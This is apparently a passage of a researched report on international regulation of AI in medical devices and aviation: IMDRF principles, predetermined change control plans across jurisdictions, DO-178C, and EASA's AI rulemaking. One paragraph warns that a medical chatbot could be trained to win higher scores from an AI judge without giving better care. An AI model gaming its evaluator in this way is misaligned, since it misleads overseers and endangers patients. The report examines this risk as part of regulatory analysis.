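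ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineers' society, commented on the draft in *IMDRF (Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled) WG Comment Form* (2024). It asked how regulators would use the principles in their decisions, which the final text does not explain. It also asked IMDRF to delete "external" from "external validation" because people interpret the term in different ways, but IMDRF kept it. ISPE also suggested that a device maker using a foundation model may only be able to make reasonable efforts to keep its test data independent of the supplier's training data. The final version of the fourth principle does not mention this case.

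ISPE had more success with the third principle. It argued that representative data are sometimes impossible to collect, for example in rare diseases, and wanted companies to be able to justify using a different dataset. In the 2021 list, data collection protocols "should ensure" adequate representation, while in the final IMDRF text they "aim to ensure" it. None of the ten principles in the final text contains the word "should", which comes close to an obligation in the draft annex for medicine factories. A device inspector would find it harder to cite a company for departing from a sentence that describes good practice.

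### The draft on the AI life cycle

The principles are too general to follow step by step, and IMDRF began work on a more detailed document soon after finishing them. The working group submitted its draft to the management committee on 16 January 2026, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026). The consultation draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93, is dated 7 April.

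IMDRF's draft, like the ten principles, has a national forerunner. The FDA's digital health centre had published a seven-step map of the AI life cycle, described in Citeline's *DHCoE AI Lifecycle Management Plan To Serve As ‘Playbook’ For Standards*. In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives, covered in Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. IMDRF's draft has eight steps, of which the first seven largely match the FDA's map and the eighth covers withdrawal.

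| Step | Example of what a manufacturer would consider | Principles that IMDRF links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Whether fixed rules would work better than a model | All |
| Data collection and management | Labelling synthetic data as such when creating them | 3, 4, 5 |
| Model building and tuning | Whether the supplier of a general-purpose model is credible | 2, 6 |
| Verification and validation | Testing on outside data, then testing the device with its users | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
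| Deployment | Releasing the device to a few sites first | 10 |
| Operations and monitoring | Logging outputs and model versions | 10 |
| Real-world performance evaluation | Finding out why clinicians often override the device | 10 |
| Sunsetting | Telling users when and why support will end | 9 |

The table shows that the 2021 list concentrated on development. Only the tenth principle covers deployment, monitoring and real-world evaluation, so the draft adds most to these steps. For example, IMDRF distinguishes between customising a device for a hospital, by choosing among settings the maker has already validated, and localising it, by retraining the model on the hospital's own data. Localising could improve the chest-scan software at a hospital with an unusual scanner, but would leave the company with a different model at each site. IMDRF therefore recommends version control and a way to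 return to an earlier version. It also mentions change plans approved in advance as one way to authorise such changes, where a country allows them.

IMDRF's links to the principles have gaps. It warns that radiologists' overreliance on a device may develop over time and escape early testing, which is a reason to check for it after sale. But it links the seventh principle, on the human and the AI together, only to planning and validation, not to any step after sale.

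The most useful part of the draft for a reviewer may be the passage on whether a device performs well enough. IMDRF lists three considerations: how serious the condition is, whether earlier or later checks in the clinic would catch an error, and how much the output matters together with how autonomously the device acts on it. The first and third closely resemble the two sides of the 2014 grid, which IMDRF now uses to consider how accurate a device must be as well as how to rank it. The draft gives no numbers for any combination of the three.

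An appendix lists common performance measures, including accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), recall (the share of real tumours that the model finds) and precision (the share of flagged scans that really have a tumour). The choice of measure matters a great deal when a disease is rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour. A model that never flags anyone is right 990 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but its recall is zero. A second model finds nine of the ten tumours but also wrongly flags 50 healthy people. Its recall is 90%, its precision is about 15% and its accuracy is 94.9%. Most hospitals would want the second model, despite its lower accuracy. IMDRF says that the measures should suit the intended use, but the appendix does not explain when accuracy misleads.

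For language models, it suggests measuring coherence and perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model can score well on both and still give fluent but wrong medical advice, so a company would need other tests to show that the advice is safe.

Another appendix covers the information that users may need from labelling, including the intended use, the patients for whom the device works, its performance in subgroups, the data and conditions of the tests before sale, its known limits and how to interpret its output. A radiologist in Brazil could learn from such a label that the company had tested its chest-scan software only on American patients. The draft also refers manufacturers to the transparency principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published in June 2024. As Al-Faruque noted, IMDRF had left these out of its ten principles, so they reached an IMDRF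 text through this draft about two years later.

Device regulators are more permissive than the factory inspectors, whose draft Annex 22 rules out critical uses of generative models and of models that keep learning. IMDRF instead describes how to monitor them. For a model that keeps learning, the maker would track how the model changes and set limits on its performance. For generative AI, the maker would also track how people use the device, since a chatbot meant for one task can easily serve another. IMDRF says its draft is not comprehensive for either kind.

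The draft also states that it is neither regulation nor guidance and that it implies no convergence of national rules. The trade press still treats it as guidance, as in Eglovitch's (2026) report on its release, *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*.

The consultation ran from 11 April to 11 July 2026, but its page (IMDRF, 2026) shows no responses, so any objections to this draft are not public. ISPE's comments on the earlier draft suggest that some of the industry will welcome this one, since it covers the guidance ISPE had requested on monitoring, retraining and links to quality systems. ISPE had also asked for a standard definition of software of unknown provenance, and the draft quotes the one ISPE recommended.

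IMDRF does not appear to have finalised the life cycle draft by early December 2026. The ten principles went from draft to final version in seven months, and at that pace the life cycle document would have been final in November. The 2025 document on software risk took a year, and the 37-page life cycle draft is closer to it in length. A final text in spring 2027 would come a little over two years after the FDA's draft guidance.

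### Who uses the ten principles

In September 2025, seven months after the final text, seven authorities reported that they had implemented the ten principles. They were the three original authors and the EU, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. By September 2026, China and Singapore had also reported implementing them, while Australia and Saudi Arabia reported partial implementation and Argentina, Brazil and Russia reported none.

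Nine authorities claimed full implementation of the principles after 19 months, compared with eight for the 2014 grid after 12 years. The principles spread faster because regulators can endorse them without changing anything, not because regulators valued them more. To follow the grid fully, a regulator may have to change how its law classifies devices. The EU reports full implementation of the principles, while its device makers also face duties under the AI Act, whose overlap with device law is disputed.

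The reports let the company with the chest-scan software organise its evidence under the same ten headings in the United States, Germany and Japan. Reviewers in these countries may still reject the evidence, and Brazil's regulator has not yet taken up the headings.

IMDRF's reports do not record whether anyone reviews or inspects against the principles, so they give no date for the first inspection that used them. The principles set no pass marks or obligations, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. A reviewer who finds test data mixed with training data would more likely object under the regulator's own rules on evidence.

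Technical standards may give inspectors firmer criteria. IMDRF called on standards bodies to develop the principles further, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has since published *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a specification on managing the data that train and test medical AI. The life cycle draft also links its steps to ISO 13485, the quality-system standard that auditors already use in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. When an auditor checks the chest-scan company's design changes, the evidence would include its records of training data and model versions.

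## Medical devices: approving changes to an algorithm in advance

When a company retrains a model, it changes the device that the regulator approved. In the United States, a company generally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) that AI devices cleared this way in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. If each retrained version needed a clearance that took this long, a company that retrained its model twice a year would have an application pending for about ten months of the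 year.

In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to an algorithm and how it will test them. The regulator reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another review. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and other regulators took up similar ideas before IMDRF's draft on the AI life cycle mentioned such plans.

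### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. The company should state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the description to a small number of specific changes that the company can test.

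For each change, the protocol sets out how the company will collect new data and keep test data apart from training data, how it will retrain the model, what performance the new version must reach, and how the company will release it, inform users and monitor the results.

In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias. It also considers how the changes interact and their combined effect, because changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

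### A new scanner, with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital that uses the chest-scan software buys a make of scanner whose images were not in the model's training data. The figures here are invented. The model finds 92% of tumours on the old scanners but only 80% on the new one. The company's authorised plan allows it to retrain the model on images from additional makes of scanner. Under the protocol, the company must then test the retrained model on 500 scans with tumours from each type of scanner, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. For each type, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of tumours found must be at least 87%.

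| Invented test | Tumours found out of 500 | Share found | Lower end of interval | Meets the 87% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, before retraining | 400 | 80% | 76% | No |
| New scanner, after retraining | 455 | 91% | 88% | Yes |
| Old scanners, after retraining | 440 | 88% | 85% | No |

Retraining fixed the problem on the new scanner but made the model worse on the old ones, so the company can't release the update. Under the FDA's guidance, it should record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The company may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test computer.

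The retrained model found 88% of tumours on the old scanners, so the update would have passed if the company had applied the 87% floor to the measured share instead of the lower end of the interval. The plan would also need a floor for scans without tumours, to limit false alarms.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because small losses could otherwise accumulate. If each update only had to come within two percentage points of the previous version, five updates could lower the model's performance from 92% to 82% while passing every test.

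Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been updated under a plan of this kind. The updated device had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

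### What falls outside a plan

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers improving detection and supporting more makes of X-ray machine. The company then retrains the model on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well. This change requires a new submission, even though the new function performs as well as the old one.

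In another example, the company changes software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the change, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission here too. A company will generally also need one to change the plan itself.

The guidance is soft law, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A competitor seeking clearance for a similar device must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that its maker has since improved under a plan.

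The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself, whereas the draft annex for medicine factories rules out self-updating software in critical work. The agency takes the device's risks into account and suggests that the company limit how far such updates can go.

A performance floor is harder to set for generative AI, because a chatbot's answer can be good or bad in many ways, whereas a scan either shows a tumour or does not. Some developers use a second language model as a judge to grade the answers. The FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). In a 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA suggested that companies could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, but it did not specify what evidence a change chosen by an AI judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention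 in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. Without one, a company could train its chatbot to get higher scores from the judge and mistake those scores for better care.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA introduced the plan in April 2019 in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The agency had already reviewed plans for changes to some genetic sequencing tests. The 2019 version had one part on how the algorithm might change and another on how those changes would be made, and the impact assessment was added later.

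The FDA drew on IMDRF's work in this proposal, using the 2014 risk grid to discuss which changes a plan could cover. For example, software that identified early signs of a disease might become an aid to a definitive diagnosis, but software for managing scars could not become a detector of melanoma. The stricter 2024 guidance requires changes to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use would be difficult to assess in advance.

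The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them on 29 December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company needs no new submission for a change consistent with an approved plan. Section 515C covers all types of device, and the plans are optional, as FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance on 4 December 2024, five years and eight months after the discussion paper. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The basic scheme did not change, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still describes the same three parts.

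### Canada, Britain and South Korea

On 24 October 2023, six months after the FDA's draft, the American, Canadian and British regulators published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and part of managing the device over its whole life. According to Almarie and colleagues, the principles build on the tenth of the same regulators' machine learning principles. In *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA said it hoped to encourage international harmonisation.

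Health Canada included the plans in its final guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025, two months after the FDA's final text and 16 months after the joint principles. The three parts of a Canadian plan closely match the FDA's. Given the regulators' earlier joint work, this is probably the clearest case of a rule about algorithms passing directly between them, without a harmonisation body.

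In Britain, the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) contains the same five principles. They give a British company a good outline for a plan, but only British device law could exempt the company from needing approval for a significant change.

South Korea reports that it has implemented the ten machine learning principles, which cover retraining but contain no exemption either. It has had a separate law on digital medical products since January 2025, so a Korean exemption would depend on that law and its rules.

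### Japan's scheme

Japan had a law on planned changes in force before the United States did. Parliament amended the law on medicines and devices in December 2019, and the scheme started on 1 September 2020, according to a notification published by PMDA, Japan's medicines and devices agency. The scheme's English name is Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice, or IDATEN.

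Under IDATEN, which covers medical devices in general and not only AI, a company asks the regulator to confirm its plan for changing a device. It can then make the planned changes by notifying the regulator, without a full application for each. Before applying for confirmation, the company must consult PMDA on whether the scheme covers its plan.

The Japanese law came only eight months after the FDA's discussion paper, which left little time for borrowing, so medicines regulation is a more likely model. IDATEN is also called a post-approval change management protocol, the name ICH's Q12 guideline uses for agreeing on a future manufacturing change in advance. ICH finished Q12 only the month before the Japanese amendment, but the draft had been public since 2017. The shared name is not proof, but if the idea did come from Q12, a harmonisation body for medicines helped to shape a rule for medical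 software.

Japanese companies may not be using IDATEN much. In its *Final Study Report for Review of SaMD utilizing AI* (January 2026), the country's federation of device makers, JFMDA, listed effective use of the scheme among the points that need further discussion.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors, has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

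The documentation must cover the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, which correspond roughly to the FDA's description and protocol. The provision does not require a separate impact assessment, though the Act's general risk management duties would partly overlap with one.

It is less clear whether Article 43(4) would help the company with the chest-scan software. The company retrains its model and sends out a new version, rather than letting the model learn in the hospital, so the exception may not apply if read literally. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so a planned retraining might not need a new assessment. The company would still have to follow EU device law, under which its notified body may need to approve the change. The EU has also postponed the duties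 for high-risk systems, so companies have not yet had to rely on the exception.

The European Commission proposed Article 43(4) of the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the FDA's paper, and both texts use the word "predetermined". The timing and wording are consistent with borrowing but don't prove it. EU product law already required a new assessment after a substantial modification, so anyone applying that rule to software that learns would have had to decide how to treat expected changes. The Act also lacks the structure of the FDA's plan. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts the United States, which leaves the matter to a sector regulator, with the EU, which addresses continual learning in the AI Act. Drafting papers that cited the FDA's proposal would be better evidence of borrowing.

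### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to Almarie and colleagues. They counted plans in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any that a summary left out. About 24% of devices from American companies had a plan (17 of 71), compared with 11% of those from foreign companies (11 of 97). Radiology had the most plans, but only 12% of its devices had one (15 of 125).

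Companies submitted all these devices before or around the time the FDA finished its guidance, so the 2024 figures may understate later use. But *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) also found low use. Most manufacturers of AI devices were not using the plans, which the study called a "missed opportunity" (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

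Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to use the plans. The design of the plans may also deter manufacturers. A company has to predict its changes and write the tests before the device is on sale, when its main concern may be getting the first approval. If the FDA is not satisfied with the plan, it may authorise the device only after the company withdraws the plan. A company that does not expect to retrain its model for several years has little reason to do the extra work.

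### Where the national versions differ

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's report on a conference panel, described the "burgeoning global adoption" of these plans. The versions share a basic idea but differ in legal form and scope.

| Jurisdiction | Legal form | Scope | How a company makes a planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute of 2022, with guidance of 2024 | All devices in the statute; AI devices in the guidance | Tests it under the plan and records it |
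| Canada | Guidance of 2025 | Machine learning devices | Follows the plan that the regulator reviewed |
| Japan | Statute in force since 2020 | Medical devices in general | Notifies the regulator |
| EU AI Act | Law of 2024 | High-risk systems that continue to learn | Stays within the changes described in the documentation |
| Britain | Joint principles of 2023 | Machine learning devices | Gets no exemption from the principles alone |

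An authorised plan is valid only in the country that authorised it. If the chest-scan company's update passes its tests for the new scanner, the company can release it to American hospitals at once. In Japan the company needs a separate confirmed plan and must notify the regulator, and in Germany it may have to wait for its notified body. Meanwhile, hospitals in the three countries would be using different versions of the same product. An error that doctors report in one country might not occur in the others, so the company would have to check each version separately.

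## Aviation: software standards and the certification of machine learning

Regulators of medicines and devices write most of their technical texts themselves, even where companies help, but aviation regulators leave much of the writing to committees of industry engineers. They take part in the committees' meetings and then decide whether to accept the result. A standard written this way has governed ordinary aircraft software in the United States and Europe for decades. In 2019 a committee began writing a standard for machine learning, which it had not published by early December 2026.

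### Who writes which rules

ICAO addresses its standards to states, not manufacturers. The standards require the state where a company designs an aircraft to certify the design against broad minimum requirements. ICAO does not prescribe how to write autopilot software.

National and regional authorities fill in the detail with airworthiness rules. The two most influential are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their rules mostly state the result a manufacturer must achieve. For example, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, but the rule doesn't specify how the manufacturer should prove that its software is good enough.

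Three standards organisations supply the method: RTCA in the United States, EUROCAE in Europe, and SAE International, an engineering society. EUROCAE has close to 50 working groups and almost 150 standards in development, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Manufacturers' engineers do most of the drafting, and staff from the authorities attend.

A finished standard counts for certification once an authority accepts it as a "means of compliance", a recognised way of showing that a product meets a rule. The FAA accepts standards through advisory circulars, which are soft law, and EASA does so through a parallel series of documents. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a company use another method if it can justify it, but requires a company that chooses the standard to follow it in all applicable respects.

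### DO-178C and its two acceptances

RTCA publishes the software standard as DO-178C, and EUROCAE publishes the same technical content as ED-12C. The standard sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. Level A software could cause a crash if it failed. A failure of Level C software could have a "major" effect, such as adding significantly to the crew's workload. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer must meet and document.

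Much of the work consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 800 feet with its wheels up. The developer breaks this requirement down into more detailed ones, writes code for each, and tests the code against the requirement. An auditor can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains it, or any requirement to its code and tests. From Level C upwards, the tests must also run every statement in the program.

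After nearly seven years of committee work, RTCA published DO-178C on 13 December 2011 and EUROCAE published the equivalent standard in January 2012. The FAA accepted DO-178C in a circular of 19 July 2013. EASA consulted on accepting the new standard from August to November 2012, received 122 comments, including some from the FAA, and adopted its own acceptance text later in 2013.

The two acceptance texts still differed, so the agencies drafted the next versions together. EASA and FAA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2017) was a joint proposal to amend both documents at once. The FAA issued its version on 21 July 2017, and Aviation Today (2017) reported EASA's that October. EASA attributes the new versions to two years of joint work and describes them as technically identical and simultaneous, although they came out three months apart. The FAA says more cautiously that it harmonised its text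 with EASA's "as far as practicable".

Despite that acceptance, the FAA's 2017 circular lets a company keep using processes built for the previous edition, DO-178B, published in 1992. The company must have used those processes before on a certified product at the same level or higher, must have no known deficiencies in them, and may not claim to have met DO-178C. Two new aircraft could therefore carry software developed under standards written almost 20 years apart.

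### What bilateral agreements add

A shared standard saves the most effort when one authority also trusts the other's certificate. The EU and the United States signed a bilateral aviation safety agreement in 2008 that took effect in 2011. The EU has similar agreements with countries including Canada, Brazil and Japan.

Under such an agreement, the authority in the designer's home territory does the full certification, and the importing authority then "validates" the result. For many minor changes and standard pieces of equipment, the importing authority accepts the certificate without a technical review. For a new aircraft, it concentrates on features that are novel or covered by rules that differ between the two sides. The agreement therefore covers the safety of the product itself, whereas the EU–US agreement on medicine factories leaves that judgement to each regulator.

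The importing authority keeps the right to conduct its own review. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, EASA reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. A machine learning system would count as novel for some years, so a European company that had satisfied EASA could expect detailed questions from the FAA as well. Common standards give the two agencies a shared vocabulary for discussing them. EASA said its 2017 software text "paves the way towards more harmonisation and mutual recognition" of each agency's work on software.

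### Why tracing fails for a neural network

A camera system might find the runway in an image and draw a box around it for the pilot. A programmer could not write code that describes what a runway looks like in rain, at dusk and from five kilometres away, so the manufacturer trains a neural network on labelled photographs. The training sets millions of numerical weights.

Machine learning breaks assumptions behind the older method. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the standards committee presented to the FAA, lists three: engineers work from requirements and known models, people design the software so that other people can understand it, and the source code traces back to what the system is supposed to do. In the runway detector, the machine produces the lowest level of the design, so no one can trace a weight to the requirement that explains it.

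The rule that tests must run every statement is also of little use for neural networks. The code that executes a network is largely a short loop that multiplies and adds, and processing a single photograph runs practically all of it. A developer could therefore meet the rule with one test and still not know whether the network recognises runways.

Flight testing can't make up the difference at the highest levels. Airworthiness guidance tolerates at most about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system is at least that reliable, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or roughly three divided by the failure rate. For a catastrophic failure, the tolerated rate is about one in a billion hours, so the same calculation gives three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Authorities do not apply such failure rates to conventional software,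 because they rely on the rigour of the development process. Machine learning needs its own development process that deserves similar trust.

### Seven years in committee

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee followed an expert panel on AI at an SAE summit in October 2018, according to Defense Daily's *SAE International Announces Formation of New Standards Committee for Artificial Intelligence*. EASA, the FAA and Brazil's aviation authority send liaisons, SAE Update (2024) reported, so three certifying authorities see each draft as it develops.

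The committee first had to establish why the existing standards could not be relied on, and it planned to publish the answer within six months. The resulting statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), came out on 30 April 2021. The next publication, a taxonomy of AI techniques, came out on 12 December 2024. It runs to 25 pages and provides no safety guidance, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024).

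SAE will publish the standard as ARP6983, and EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324. A first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a consultation on 1 August, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and it ran until mid-September. At that point the committee expected a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June.

The June date passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The target may just be a placeholder for "this year", because the same page dates the statement of concerns to 31 December 2020 and the taxonomy to 31 December 2024, while SAE gives different dates for both. Three supporting reports, including one on worked use cases, have a target of mid-2027, so the first companies to use the standard may not have the examples.

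DO-178C also took about seven years, and the committee started from an existing edition. If the FAA then needs another 19 months, it would accept the new standard around mid-2028. A company could propose using the standard on a single project before then, since an advisory circular is never the only permitted route, but it would have to persuade the FAA case by case.

### The draft applied to a runway camera

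The committee limited its new guidance to the part of the system that uses machine learning, which it calls the "machine learning constituent". A constituent is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, assured as a single unit. The camera's network and the step that crops and rescales its images would form one constituent. The display, the power supply and the ordinary code around it would stay under DO-178C and the other existing standards.

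Before using the standard, the manufacturer assesses how serious a failure of the camera would be. The first edition covers nothing above Level C or its equivalents for air traffic systems. It might cover a camera that helps a pilot who can also see the runway, but it would not cover one that guides a landing in fog too thick for the pilot to see anything.

This limit works only if companies assess the severity of failures correctly. Boeing had rated a malfunction of the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes as no worse than major in normal flight. If a company made the same mistake with a neural network, the standard would cover a system it should exclude.

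The first edition also covers only static models trained by supervised learning, that is, on labelled examples. It leaves out information security and human factors. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in a second edition. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so they presumably will not be covered until a later edition either.

The manufacturer next describes the conditions in which the camera is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. These would include distances, approach angles, light, weather and types of runway. The domain partly serves the purpose of detailed requirements in ordinary software, because it determines which data the manufacturer must collect.

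An invented example shows why this takes effort. Suppose the domain has four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five distance bands, three runway surfaces, and wet or dry ground, which makes 480 combinations. The company tests the camera on 48,000 photographs, an average of 100 per combination, but it took 90% of them in clear daylight, which accounts for only 30 combinations. The other 450 combinations share 4,800 photographs, or about 11 each. If the network finds the runway in all 11 photographs of a snowy approach at dusk, its true failure rate there could be as high as 24%.

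"Learning assurance" is evidence that a model's training process was sound. The term comes from a study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, reported in Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The evidence covers how the company selected and labelled its data, whether the model performs as well on new images as on those it learned from, and whether small disturbances, such as a smear on the lens, change its answer. Under DO-178C a company explains why each line of code exists, while for learning assurance it explains why it should expect the model to behave well on images nobody has tested.

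The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as performance against thresholds, with some errors accepted. They also state that a deployed model is simply software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. An approved runway camera would then count as correct even though it missed some runways, and the pilot and the rest of the aircraft would have to cope with the misses.

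### EASA's proposal and the FAA's roadmap

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and a second in May 2023, without waiting for the committee. It has also published a series of concept papers that work much like draft guidance, with Issue 2 in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. The committee has compared its objectives with those in EASA's concept paper, so EASA's ideas were shaping the industry standard before EASA had made any rule.

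EASA classifies AI by how the system and the person share the work. The levels below follow EASA (2026), and the examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Marking the runway for the pilot |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Rerouting around a storm while the pilot watches |
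| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone with nobody on the controls |

Unlike the software levels, these levels don't depend on how much harm an error could cause. The runway camera is at EASA's Level 1 in both sunshine and fog because it only advises. But a wrong answer could do far more harm in fog, and the committee's standard would exclude that use.

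EASA took the first formal rulemaking step on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications on what EASA calls AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace, which reported a three-month consultation, these cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. The proposal is generic, and a second is to carry it into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but EASA's list of recent AI work in September 2026 did not include it.

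For that second step, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling. Until EASA amends them, a manufacturer has general specifications for trustworthy AI but no text that connects those specifications to the certificate it needs.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter requirements. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and it rejects any lower standard of control for products labelled AI. Read literally, this would rule out the runway camera, since the committee accepts that people can't directly understand a trained model's design. EASA asks for explanation suited to the situation. The pilot might need to know when the camera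 is unsure, while an accident investigator would need the recorded images and outputs. Whether that is enough depends on how far one accepts good test results in place of an understandable design, and most of the argument over certifying neural networks is about this question.

The FAA has not gone as far. An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance. The FAA began planning a roadmap in January 2023 and started writing it that May (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The Air Current reported that the agency released the 31-page document on 24 July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. Its seven guiding principles include using existing aviation processes and treating AI as a tool, not a human.

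Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's roadmap has a timeline ending with fully autonomous airliners around 2050, whereas the FAA's has no dates. A roadmap also sets no requirements for manufacturers.

The agencies take similar positions on technical matters. The FAA, like the committee, separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. According to the roadmap, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, a manufacturer may use data from service to improve a model offline, but it must assure each new version, which limits how often it can release one. Medical device regulators ease the same limit by approving plans for changes in advance.

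The FAA may be waiting for the committee. It usually accepts industry standards, and this one would save it from writing its own. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in a US government library, covers work from 2021 to 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Article 108 of the AI Act

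The EU's AI Act treats aviation differently from medical devices. The maker of the chest-scan software must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, in addition to device law. Aircraft remain under aviation law, but the Act changes what that law must contain.

Article 108 does this by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic services or drones, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The manufacturer of the runway camera therefore deals only with EASA and meets the Act's requirements in the form EASA gives them. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that part of the Act.

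The phrase "take into account" lets EASA adapt the obligations. A human oversight obligation written for software that ranks job applicants makes little sense for a system that must react within a second, and EASA can replace it with a rule about alerts and handover to the pilot. The drawback is delay, because Article 108 imposes no duty on manufacturers until the aviation rules change.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which also postponed its high-risk duties, changed the aviation regulation a second time. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the text that Parliament adopted that June. The change appears to extend the same instruction to fields that Article 108 left out, such as flight operations and aerodromes. EASA's terms of reference had already listed aerodromes for later coverage. The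 amendments also provide for real-world testing of high-risk AI under a group of sector laws that includes aviation.

The cross-sector AI Act sped up EASA in one respect. EASA had been writing concept papers for years, and it issued its first formal proposal 15 months after the Act entered into force, citing the Act as the reason. The FAA, which has no such law to implement, has made no comparable proposal.

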